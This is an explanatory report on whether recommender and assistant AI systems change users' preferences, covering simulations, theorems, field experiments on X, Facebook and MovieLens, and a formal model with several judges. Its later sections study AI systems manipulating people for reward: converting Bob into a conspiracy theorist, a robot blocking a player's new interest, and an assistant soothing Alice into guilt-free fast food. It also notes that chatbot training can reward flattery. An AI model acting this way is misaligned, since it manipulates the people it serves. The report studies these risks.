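To predict the shifts, they trained a transformer, a type of neural network that handles sequences, on 7,500 simulated user histories of ten steps each. The method works as follows:

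1. The network reads the menus a user has seen and the choices she has made, then estimates the range of preferences she is likely to have at the next step.
2. A rule supplied by the researchers converts these preferences and the next menu into the probability that she will choose each item. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the choices in the data.
3. To try out a new recommender, the researchers take the menu it would show next and draw a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities. They add both to her history and repeat the process.

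Averaging many of these runs gives a forecast of her preferences. Training doesn't use users' true preferences, so in principle the network could learn from the logs of a real platform. Carroll and colleagues also use a related method to estimate a user's initial preferences and how those preferences would have developed under another recommender.

On 2,500 histories kept back for testing, the network was almost as accurate as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. It remained accurate when the choice rule was somewhat wrong, but larger errors in the rule made its estimates worse. It also predicted fairly well how preferences would drift with random menus. That test was not very demanding, because half of the training data came from a recommender that showed a random menu 80 percent of the time.

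### The price of staying close

To penalise unwanted shifts, Carroll and colleagues judge each item the user chooses by three sets of preferences:

training score = engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

A user's natural preferences are the ones she would have developed if the menus of content she saw had been random. Ideally, they would be the preferences of someone who could directly access all the content and take it all in. Random menus are a rough substitute, but they at least remove the recommender's influence over what she sees.

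If a comedy fan becomes a drama fan only because of the recommender, a drama scores well by her current preferences but poorly by her initial preferences and her natural preferences, which are the ones she would have had without the recommender. If she would have come to like drama anyway, it also scores well by her natural preferences, so the penalty is smaller.

The table shows the total scores of four systems, averaged over 1,000 runs. The researchers trained these systems directly on the simulated users, without the transformer's predictions.

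| System | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system produced more engagement than the myopic one, 7.49 compared with 5.71. But it scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, while the myopic system scored 1.99. A score near zero means that, on average, users would initially have been indifferent to what they ended up choosing.

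With the penalty, the long-horizon system scored 6.21 by initial preferences, while its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30 percent and leaves the system with less engagement than the ordinary myopic one. A company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to choose it. Its high scores on the other measures are unsurprising, since it was trained to raise them. They show that the penalty can change a system's behaviour, but they aren't independent evidence that these are the right things to measure.

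A real company would have to rely on a learned model of its users, so Carroll and colleagues also trained systems on users simulated by the transformer. The penalised long-horizon system trained this way scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures when tested on the original users, fairly close to the version trained directly on those users.

The transformer was less reliable at estimating the size of the harm. It gave the unpenalised long-horizon system from the table a score of 2.05 by natural preferences, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system higher overall. A company could therefore use such a model to choose the better of two recommenders and still badly underestimate how far the worse one would shift its users' preferences.

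### What a longer horizon changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that no planning horizon is safe in general, although the simulations might suggest that recommenders should stay myopic. By their test, a system has an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy (best rule for choosing actions) makes their preferences develop differently than if the system did nothing.

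A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 clips to teach someone the rules of cricket, a system trained on sequences of 10 clips can't learn what happens after she knows the rules.

A longer planning horizon can make it worthwhile for a service to change its users' preferences. Suppose a service can turn a casual viewer into a cricket fan by showing her introductory clips for ten evenings. She watches ten minutes less than usual on each of those evenings, then two minutes more than usual on every evening after that. The service loses 100 minutes of viewing and needs another 50 evenings to make up for them. To maximize her viewing over 30 evenings, it should leave her as she is, but to maximize it over a year, it should turn her into a fan.

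Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who can have one of two sets of preferences. The system can take an action that permanently changes her from the original set to the other. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, where each step is judged by her preferences at the time. Then every optimal policy changes her if the horizon is long enough, because any reward lost in making the change is fixed, while the gain grows with the horizon.

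The theorem depends on the change being permanent. If the viewer's interest in cricket faded without regular introductory clips, the service would have to keep showing them, losing viewing time whenever it did, and might never gain overall. The theorem also counts later rewards in full, whereas many reinforcement learning systems give them less weight. If each evening counts 5 percent less than the one before, the viewer's extra viewing as a fan is worth only about 24 minutes in total. Converting her loses about 80 minutes, so the service should never do it.

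A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to show clickbait, as in an example from Carroll and colleagues. Clickbait earns more engagement than an ordinary recommendation at first, but it makes people lose trust in the service, so they respond less to later recommendations. A myopic system shows clickbait every time because its objective excludes the later loss, while a system with a longer horizon avoids it.

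The rewards in Krueger and colleagues' game fit this case well if defecting stands for clickbait and cooperating for an honest headline. Starting with a reader who trusts the service, ten clickbait headlines in a row give a total reward of −4, while ten honest ones give 0. The program that passes their test by always defecting would drive readers away. Whether a short horizon protects people therefore depends on whether influencing them reduces the service's engagement now or later.

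A long horizon only helps if the harm eventually reduces the system's reward. Readers who feel cheated by clickbait click less, which lowers the reward. But the polarised users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation click more, so a longer horizon does not penalise polarising them.

### Long-horizon systems in use

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that it described this work in a 2019 talk. More recent live trials of RecoMind, and others at Kuaishou and Pinterest, measured engagement and return visits, not changes in users' tastes.

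The Kuaishou system is designed to build lasting relationships between viewers and creators, so it could benefit from changing viewers' tastes. But its small gain in weekly retention could have come from better matches between viewers and creators instead.

A company could look for preference shifts by giving users from both groups in such a trial the same feed after it ends. If the groups started with similar users and equally few had left, a lasting difference in what they chose would suggest that the long-horizon system had changed them. The system could have changed what they know about as well as what they like, as with the blogger's new YouTube channel.

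## What have experiments on real users found?

A change in users' clicks doesn't prove that a recommender has changed their tastes. The options they were shown or the service's estimate of their preferences may have changed, or users may be trying to influence what it recommends. Someone might give a dull comedy a thumbs-up to get more comedies, or ignore one she would enjoy because she doesn't want many more like it.

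### Clicks meant for the algorithm

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. The researchers recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657. In each of two five-minute sessions, participants could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random regardless of what participants did, so groups of participants could differ only because of what the researchers had told each group.

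Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave a control group no information. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for the second. One sentence of instructions is unlikely to have changed anyone's taste in music, but a system that treated likes as preferences would have recorded a large difference in taste.

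Some of this may be obedience, since telling people that likes matter is close to asking for them. But people told about listening time also gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the control group, although their instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes.

The researchers had also promised a random half of the participants personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the public's taste in music. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, apparently to give the algorithm more information.

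If people were adapting to the algorithm, knowing what it tracked should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of that. Some of the extra activity may instead have come from greater interest in a study that offered something in return.

In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent of participants described similar behaviour on real platforms. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or extra accounts to keep a friend's link from affecting their recommendations. The 47 percent is rough. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and the survey question suggested examples.

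According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a theoretical paper, data collected under one algorithm don't show how strategic users would behave under another. This is a problem for companies that compare recommenders by counting responses. Cen and colleagues point out that likes could rise under a new recommender because users are less happy with it and trying harder to correct it.

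Clicks alone therefore can't show that users' preferences have shifted. After a randomised trial, researchers would need to measure what users like in a setting where they have no reason to try to influence their recommendations.

### A number beside the film

Many services have displayed a predicted rating next to each film. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments on whether such predictions affect people's own ratings. In two of them, participants saw a television programme's rating, supposedly from a recommender, and rated the programme themselves right after watching it. Their ratings moved towards the displayed number, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

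The third experiment varied how far the displayed number was from the system's real prediction. People's ratings shifted roughly in proportion to that difference. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

People in these comparisons rated the same programmes, so differences in what they were offered can't explain the result. But someone who rates a programme 4 instead of 3 hasn't necessarily enjoyed it more, and ratings given minutes after watching don't show that any change lasted.

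Anchoring still matters for a system that learns from ratings. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the service displays a prediction of four and she gives it 3.4. Displaying the prediction has reduced its apparent error from one star to 0.6, and the inflated rating becomes training data.

### Six months on MovieLens

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied whether recommendations do more than remind people that a film exists. For six months, they followed more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each user, they took the 750 films at the top of the site's recommendations and divided them at random into three groups with similar predicted ratings:

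- The site could recommend films from one group, and surveys asked the user how good she expected some of them to be.
- For another group, the surveys asked the same question but the site made no recommendations.
- The site neither recommended the remaining films nor asked about them.

Users watched 1.2 percent of the films in the last group. Asking about a film in a survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised it by 1.8 points, to 3.0 percent. Drawing attention to a film therefore had about a ninth of the effect of recommending it, though mere exposure may have played some part.

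Recommendations seem to have worked mainly by giving users information. They raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent, while the survey question alone had no measurable effect. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. Users were also more likely to watch films they expected to be good.

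What a viewer expects of a film she hasn't seen is different from her preferences. She may choose differently because she knows more, even though her taste hasn't changed, as with the blogger's new YouTube channel.

What people learn can also affect their later choices. Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching a film changed people's beliefs about similar films, although a recommendation alone did not. A viewer who followed several recommendations for thrillers could keep choosing them because she had become better at predicting which ones she would enjoy. Her viewing record would look much like that of someone who had acquired a taste for thrillers.

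### A reminder to go to bed

A change in behaviour can also last because the recommender has learned something, even if the user hasn't changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos of under 30 seconds that reminded viewers to go to sleep.

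The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking score of the reminders for a random tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once a reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group. About 18.5 percent of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group.

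The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the treatment group used the app 14.75 percent more between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks before the difference became too small to detect.

Among people who received a reminder because of the experiment, the estimated increase in late-night use was 93 percent. This figure is misleadingly high because it compares their increase with average late-night use across the whole sample. That average includes the roughly one-third of users who never opened the app at night during the experiment, whom the boost could not reach.

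Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The reminders prompted responses that the system would not otherwise have recorded, and it adjusted its recommendations to match. In their account, the campaign could change the recommendations without changing users' underlying preferences, because it corrected an estimate that had stayed wrong while the system collected little data on content it rarely showed.

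The researchers inferred from the feeds that the recommender had updated its estimates, but did not observe this directly. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos took up a 3.9 percent larger share of treated users' recommendations than of the control group's. Sport gained 1.3 percent and videos about cars lost 1.8 percent. These are relative changes, so the gaming share rose only from 3.92 to about 4.07 percent of recommendations. In general, the categories that gained most were those celebrity fans had been seeing before the experiment.

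The evidence is suggestive, but some of it is weak. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6 percent after the campaign, far less than gaming. The theory also predicts the largest change for users who had received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are largest for this group, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

Time of day is another possible explanation. The recommender takes it into account, so people who stay up later may get more of whatever the system normally recommends at 2 a.m. Their feeds could then change even if the system had learned nothing new about their preferences. This would not explain why the reminders kept them up.

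In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matches between users and individual videos. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the reminders did not target, didn't rise, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the celebrities strengthened people's attachment to the platform.

Users' behaviour changed for weeks after the reminders, which were a very small intervention. Users may have remembered the reminders for that long, but the recommender's record of their responses could produce the same pattern in the log even if they had forgotten the reminders by the next day.

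### Seven weeks on X

Researchers can measure political opinions with surveys, since people's answers don't affect their feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind, published in *Nature* in February 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active X users in the United States during the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned them to one of two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts users followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts users didn't follow.

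The researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The study could therefore test the effect of switching the algorithm on in the first group and of switching it off in the second.

The table shows the results as percentages. The policy priority figures are average scores for how closely people's priorities matched Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other figures are shares of people.

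| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

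Turning on the algorithm shifted policy priorities by 4.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also shifted an index of all the policy and current events questions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning off the algorithm had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties.

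The study didn't test whether switching the algorithm off reverses the changes in opinion that come from switching it on, because nobody in the study switched it on and then off. Participants were also supposed to stay on their assigned feed until they had completed the final survey, so the results don't show how long their new opinions would have lasted without the algorithm.

After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers similar to those of people who had been using it all along. This fits the idea that the algorithm has most of its effect early. However, the two groups already differed before the switch, as people who had chosen the chronological feed were older on average, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news.

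Gauthier and colleagues found the same results after adjusting for such differences, but they can't rule out that the groups also differed in personality. For example, people who choose a chronological feed may want more control over what they see and might react differently to an algorithm. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

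### An effect stored in the follow list

The algorithm changed the political content that people saw. Among the first 100 posts in each feed, political activists accounted for 27.3 percent in the algorithmic feed and 21.5 percent in the chronological one. News organisations accounted for 11.3 percent and 26.7 percent, respectively. Conservative posts were also more common in the algorithmic feed, at 17.1 percent compared with 14.6 percent.

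People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts appear in the chronological feed too, so the researchers checked what these people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting.

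Suppose a user follows 40 accounts, none of them run by activists. During seven weeks with the algorithmic feed, she discovers and follows ten activists. If all the accounts post equally often, a fifth of the posts she sees after returning to the chronological feed will come from activists. She will keep seeing their posts until she unfollows them, even if she has forgotten the ones that led her to follow them.

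The effect can therefore continue without any lasting memory in the person. A researcher who fitted one of the tallying models to the user's behaviour might estimate a very long memory, because the effect of her seven weeks with the algorithm would not fade. But the new posts would be sustaining the effect, and deleting ten accounts from a list might end it.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no effect partly because people who had used it for a long time had already followed accounts that it had promoted. This explanation is plausible, but it may apply to only some of those people. Even among people who switched the algorithm on during the study and whose follow lists the researchers could see, about 88 percent followed no conservative account. The evidence on what participants' feeds contained also comes from a small group who installed a browser extension.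 Nobody tested whether removing the new accounts would have reversed the change in opinion.

### Other experiments on political feeds

The results from X seem to conflict with a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some users a chronological feed for three months instead of the algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Related studies of reshared posts and of content from like-minded sources on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

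In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. The extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up for some users and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

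Research on YouTube has mostly looked for filter bubbles, in which a recommender shows people more and more of what they already agree with. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles. One of the YouTube studies used automated accounts, which can show what the recommender offers but not how it changes viewers' opinions.

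*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 9,000 people used a custom-built site that resembled YouTube and showed real videos. The researchers gave some people balanced recommendations and others recommendations that leaned to one side. The difference in recommendations had little effect on people's opinions on policy, although the exposure was brief.

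| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Duration | Effect on political views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, algorithm on | Chronological feed to algorithmic feed | 7 weeks | More conservative on current issues, no change in party identification |
| X, algorithm off | Algorithmic feed to chronological feed | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram | Algorithmic feed to chronological feed | 3 months | None detected |
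| Re-ranking on X | Position of hostile political posts | 10 days | Feelings towards the other party changed |
| Site resembling YouTube | Balance of recommended videos | Short-term | Little effect on policy opinions |

### Why the results differ

Researchers found an effect after ten days on X but none after three months on Facebook and Instagram, so the length of the experiment doesn't explain the difference. A longer experiment can still reveal changes that a shorter one would miss, but only if the treatment changes something that affects people's views.

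The direction of the switch explains more. Both experiments that moved people from an algorithmic to a chronological feed found no effect on their attitudes. These people had already used the algorithm, so the experiments measured the effect of removing it, not the effect of having used it. If its influence comes mostly from the first few weeks, or from accounts that people still follow, removing it later will appear to have no effect.

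Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether are consistent with this, because quitting also cuts off posts from followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues report that political polarisation fell in a 2018 experiment in which people deactivated Facebook. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' pre-registered significance threshold. Leaving Facebook also frees up time for other things, so these results don't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

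The platform probably matters as well. In 2023, X's algorithm increased the share of conservative posts among the political posts shown to both Democrats and other users. If an algorithm instead promotes whatever each user already agrees with, it might move some people to the left and others to the right. Their average opinion would then stay the same even if many individuals had changed, but a measure of polarisation could detect the change.

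The results may depend just as much on which outcome researchers measure. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift faster than deeper political identities. This could explain why views on the Trump investigations changed in seven weeks while party identification didn't. But feelings towards the other party changed in ten days when Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked hostile posts. Such feelings can evidently change quickly if researchers target the posts most likely to affect them.

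These explanations overlap, and the experiments can't separate them. The only large test of switching an algorithm on took place on X, in one summer, among people who had previously chosen not to use it. Researchers could learn more by switching the algorithm on for such people and then off again, and by also removing, for a random half of them, any accounts they had started to follow while it was on. If opinions returned to their earlier level only in that half, the new accounts were probably sustaining the effect. If opinions stayed changed in both halves, the effect no longer depended on those accounts.

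### Tastes away from the platform

None of these experiments randomly varied what people saw over many months and then tested their tastes away from the platform. The MovieLens study lasted six months, but its main results concern what people watched and what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Luo and colleagues tracked users for two months, but only through their behaviour on the app. The surveys on X measured political opinions, which may change more or less easily than tastes in entertainment.

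To test for a lasting change in taste, researchers could give some users more documentaries for six months and others more comedies. After a break from the service, both groups would watch and rate the same films outside it, without seeing predicted ratings. The films would need to be new to everyone so that familiarity with a particular series or actor didn't affect the ratings. A second test some months later would show how much of any difference remained.

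The study would need to be fairly large. If the effect on taste were 0.12 standard deviations, the same as the effect on the political index on X, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,100 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would require about 6,300 in each.

Keeping those people in the study could be harder than recruiting them. About a fifth of participants dropped out of the X experiment in seven weeks, and those who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave. Over six months, people who disliked their new recommendations might leave first, which would make it look as if those who stayed had come to like theirs.

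## Which version of the user should judge the result?

If a service turns a comedy fan into a drama fan, her earlier and later selves may disagree about whether it served her well. Scoring the service by complete policy regret means using the drama fan's judgment, because that measure adds up losses as they occur. The loss for each film depends on the viewer's preferences on the evening she watches it, after everything the algorithm has already shown her.

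For the viewer with an acquired taste for drama, showing dramas on all 100 evenings has an expected loss of 14, compared with 30 for comedies. She also satisfies repeated exposure optimality, so the best plan is to show her dramas until she prefers them and then keep showing them. But the first ten dramas change her taste, which affects how she responds to the other 90. With the taste she had when she signed up, she would have given up on half of all the dramas, for an expected loss of 50.

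A user may judge the same recommendations differently before and after repeated exposure. Malik and colleagues suggest that a viewer needs several exposures to find out what she likes. If so, her later response is simply better informed.

However, their model contains only the losses, which can be the same for a viewer who discovers that she likes drama and one who gradually comes to believe something false. If the comedies were local news reports and the dramas were videos claiming that the moon landings were staged, every number would stay the same, and the videos would still be the better choice under complete policy regret.

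### A model with several judges

The standard model for planning a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues extend it to people whose evaluations can change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

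- the possible states of the outside world, s
- the possible cognitive states of the person, θ (theta), which cover anything internal that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions, a, that the system can take
- a rule giving the probability that an action moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- a separate reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each cognitive state

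Any version of the person can score any step, including steps when she was in a different cognitive state. For example, her sober self can judge what she did when drunk, and vice versa. The best policy for each version is the one with the highest total reward under that version's reward function.

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version of the user that the system could produce. The designer then has to decide which versions' judgments should count. If all the versions agree on a best policy, the designer can choose that one.

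Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer who treats the person's preferences as part of the state of the world, and uses a single reward function that depends on them, must still specify which version of the person scores each step. They also prove that once the designer has chosen a formula for scoring whole histories, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, whichever version the formula uses as the judge.

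Some changes in response don't raise this question. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and few would say her values have changed. Carroll and colleagues consider it debatable whether satiation should count as a change in the reward function and leave the decision to whoever uses the model. If a viewer is tired of comedies tonight, her response tonight seems the right one to use.

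### Ten steps with Bob

In the main example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original state. The table shows how each version of Bob scores each action.

| Version of Bob | System shows conspiracies | System does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

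Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the system runs for ten steps. If it always shows him conspiracies, he hates the first and likes the other nine, so the scores he gives at the time add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If it never shows him conspiracies, he gives each step a score of 10, for a total of 100.

| Who scores the ten steps | Always shows conspiracies | Never shows them |
| --- | --- | --- |
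| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Original Bob throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |

It is unclear what the system should do, because the original Bob wants it never to show him conspiracies, while the conspiracy theorist he becomes wants it always to show them. If Bob's scores at each step are added up, influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone from three steps onwards. Over two steps, influencing him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, but over three steps the totals are 100 and 30.

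Someone who favors scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time could accept this result, because if the numbers are right, Bob gets far more out of life as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the total of 800 depends on two disputed assumptions. One is that a person's good can be added up over time, and the other is that a point from one version of Bob is worth as much as a point from another.

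They also consider whether the original Bob should object more strongly when the system will run for longer, because he has more to lose. If he scores the first conspiracy at −1,000, always showing conspiracies earns a total of −100, so the system doesn't turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But the conspiracy theorist he would become could exaggerate too. If that later Bob raised his score to 200 per step, the total would be back at 800, and the original Bob would have to raise his objection again.

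The example depends on the numbers. If the conspiracy theorist scored each conspiracy at 5, converting Bob would not raise the total score over any number of steps, since he already gives 10 for being left alone.

### The same numbers, another story

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, and energised Diana scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Energised Diana also wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, though she won't want it then.

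Many people would side with Bob as he originally was, but with Diana after she was energised. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the structure of the problem and the scores can't give both answers. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that designers could learn everything relevant from people.

A designer could also have the system score each step as the user would if her beliefs were correct, an option that Carroll and colleagues mention. This would probably protect Bob while still allowing the trainer to nudge Diana. But someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easier for the moon landings than for most political disputes. It also doesn't help with the comedy fan who becomes a drama fan, since neither version of her is mistaken about anything.

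### Keeping the first judge

Scoring every outcome by the user's initial preferences seems a natural way to protect her, because the system then gets no higher score for making her easier to please. In Bob's case, it leaves his original preferences alone.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will instead show him conspiracies at every step. If he lost interest and wanted them to stop, the system would show him more until he was a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where a system keeps a person's evaluations from changing when they otherwise would have. They adapt the term from discussions of whole societies whose values become fixed.

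They also describe how lock-in could arise in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot helps a human player. At first, she cares only about the score and about delivering finished soups. Whenever she puts an onion in a pot, her liking for onion work moves halfway towards its maximum. Suppose she wanders across the kitchen and could bring back an onion with almost no effort, which would help the score. Putting that one onion in a pot would make her like onion work as much as delivering soups, and she would then spend less time on deliveries. A robot that went by her initial preferences would therefore have a reason to block her.

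This is worse than a feed that fails to keep up with its user's interests, because the robot gains by stopping the new interest from forming. Learning her preferences again later may not help, because if the robot has succeeded, she will report the same ones.

A system that judges results by a user's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs, however miserable he becomes, because his later scores don't count.

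Carroll and colleagues count this as undesirable. But Derek knew that poetry wouldn't make him happy and wanted it anyway, so someone who thinks achievement matters more than happiness could say that the assistant did him a favour.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. The table shows the best policy under each for Bob, who starts in his original state, and for Derek, who starts out wanting to be a poet.

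| Objective | What it rewards | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | High scores from the person as she is at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours changing people into versions that give higher scores |
| Final | High scores for every step from the person as she is at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Allows any influence that the final version approves of |
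| Initial | High scores for every step from the person as she was at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Can lock preferences in, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | High scores from the person as she would have been at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Ignores improvements that only the system could bring about, and can still cause unwanted changes |
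| Constrained | High real-time scores, but only from policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | A high score for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Ignores later harm, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | High scores for every step from one version that the designer has chosen | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
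| No version worse off | Policies that every version scores at least as highly as having no system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May allow only doing nothing |

Complete policy regret belongs with the real-time objective, since it counts each loss when it happens. Carroll and colleagues also put recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in this category, because engagement measures how a user responds at the time. Ordinary recommenders that predict only the next response are closer to the myopic objective. In 2022, Carroll and other researchers tested a penalty for preference shifts that added together the real-time, initial and natural-shifts scores.

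The real-time objective can even favour a change that no version of the person wants. Suppose a user scores a good article at 10 and a silly quiz at 5, but taking one quiz permanently raises all her scores by 90 points. Ten articles earn 10 × 10 = 100, while one quiz followed by nine articles earns 5 + 9 × 100 = 905. The system therefore shows her the quiz, even though both the original and the changed user would prefer ten articles by 5 points if they scored all ten steps.

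The final objective gives a system still more freedom. Under it, Bob the conspiracy theorist scores the first step too, so converting him is worthwhile even if there is only one step. The best plan for Derek is to keep him a poet until the last step and then stop, because he then goes back to dreaming of poetry and approves of all the time he spent on it.

In a less contrived case, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant optimizes for her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries may be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and endorses the result, which would have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues see a similar risk in standard chatbot training, which can reward flattery or hiding information because people rate an answer after reading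 it.

The natural-shifts objective allows for people who would have changed anyway, which should reduce lock-in, but it can still favour clickbait. A reader who has only had ordinary news recommendations trusts the service and scores clickbait more highly than news. If that reader provides all the scores, the best policy under this objective is to show clickbait every time, because the real reader's disappointment doesn't count.

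The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right version of the user. One candidate is an idealised version who is fully informed and calm. But nobody can put a real person into that state and ask her what she thinks, so the designer would have to guess.

### When every version has a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the system must choose one for which switching to any other would not raise one version's score without lowering another's.

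Unlike the constrained objective, this rule allows a system to change people. Suppose a pupil finds Spanish lessons dull but already wants to speak Spanish enough to sit through them. She prefers taking the course to not taking it, both before and after she learns Spanish, so the rule allows it.

The rule would not allow the acquired taste for drama. Suppose that without the service, the viewer would watch comedies. Her original version would veto every drama, because each has an expected loss of 0.5 for her, compared with 0.3 for a comedy. She would never become the viewer who finishes nine dramas out of ten. The veto that protects the original Bob from conspiracies would also keep her from a harmless pleasure.

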